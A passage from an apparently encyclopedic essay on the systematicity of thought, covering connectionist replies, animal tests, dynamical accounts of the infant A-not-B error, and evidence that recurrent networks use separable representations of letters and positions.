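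Martínez-Manrique also judged that connectionists had never satisfactorily answered the original challenge, partly because they didn't agree on an answer. He wrote before today's language models, and the results from GPT-OSS give connectionists a better candidate answer than he had available. But the results bear mainly on representations, and much less on the claim that thought *must* be systematic.

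The dispute over animals should be testable in many species, using pairs such as "square above circle" and "circle above square". An animal that learned one but could never learn the other would be a counterexample. Success at both would be harder to interpret, since the animal could be using a separate detector for each arrangement, with no parts shared between them.

### Cognition without parts

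A more radical view is that some or all of cognition has no separable units. Supporters of *dynamical* accounts describe the brain, body and surroundings as a single system whose elements constantly influence one another. On this view, it may make no sense to ask what each part of the system represents.

The best-known example is a mistake that infants make at about eight to ten months. An adult hides a toy several times at place A, and the infant finds it there. When the adult then hides it at place B, in full view, the infant often still reaches for A. Jean Piaget thought that such infants had an incomplete concept of an object. Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and colleagues explained the mistake without any concept of objects. In their account, the sight of the adult's action competes with the lingering effect of earlier reaches. They found that infants make the mistake even with just two lids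 and no hidden toy. Infants who had been sitting also reached correctly much more often if someone stood them up before the adult hid the toy at B. A change of posture shouldn't improve an infant's concept of an object, but it could disrupt the memory of a particular movement.

This dynamical account is a strong explanation of why an infant reaches in one direction, and it gives us a reason not to credit a thinker with concepts on the basis of one kind of behaviour. It doesn't explain why people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and supporters of dynamical accounts haven't explained this in as much detail as Smolensky has.

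Constant interaction between the elements of a system also doesn't rule out separable units. One of the designs that McCoy and colleagues tested was a recurrent network, in which each element's activity at every step can depend on the activity of all the others at the step before. Such a network is a dynamical system, and no single element in it stood for a letter or a position. Yet a formula with separate lists for letters and positions could replace its activations almost perfectly, and subtracting one letter and adding another changed the network's answers as predicted.
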